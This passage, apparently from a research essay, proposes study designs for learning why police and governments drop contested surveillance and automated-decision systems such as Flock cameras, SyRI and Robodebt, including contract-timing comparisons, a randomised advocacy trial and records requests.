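A stronger study would start from a list of owners rather than a list of scandals. Researchers could take every police force that bought a particular product and follow each one, as a single case, from the date of purchase, whether or not anyone complained. They would record protests, press coverage, lawsuits, contract dates and the date use ended, if it did. This would include systems that nobody challenged and show how often owners drop a product without any campaign. Vendors seldom publish their customer lists, so researchers would have to rely on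 procurement records and records requests.

Whoever scores the factors should not know how the case ended, because it is easy to judge that a coalition was strong, or a harm obvious, once the owner has given in. A second researcher could score the same dated documents with everything after the decision removed.

Contract dates could help show whether a scandal leads cities to drop a system. Cities usually set expiry dates years in advance, so it is largely luck whether a contract expires just before or just after a scandal. Researchers could compare cities whose Flock contracts came up for renewal shortly before May 2025, when the abortion-related search of its cameras became public, with those whose contracts came up shortly after. If many more cities in the later group refused to renew, the news probably influenced their decisions, unless something else changed at about the same time, such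 as local worries about immigration enforcement.

An advocacy group that can't help every town that asks could run a trial by choosing at random which ones get help with records requests and audits. Suppose that 10% of towns would drop a product within two years without help, and 25% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 100 towns with help and 100 without. That might be possible for licence-plate cameras, but a trial could not work for SyRI or Robodebt, which were each run by a single national government.

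For systems like those, researchers need to see how officials made the decision. Australia's royal commission obtained the legal advice that the government had received before Robodebt began, which news reports could not have supplied. Few researchers have a royal commission's powers, but they can request internal emails after a system has closed. They can also interview the officials who were there, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. Such interviews may be hard to arrange, since Redden and colleagues could not always find people willing to talk and then had to rely heavily on published material.
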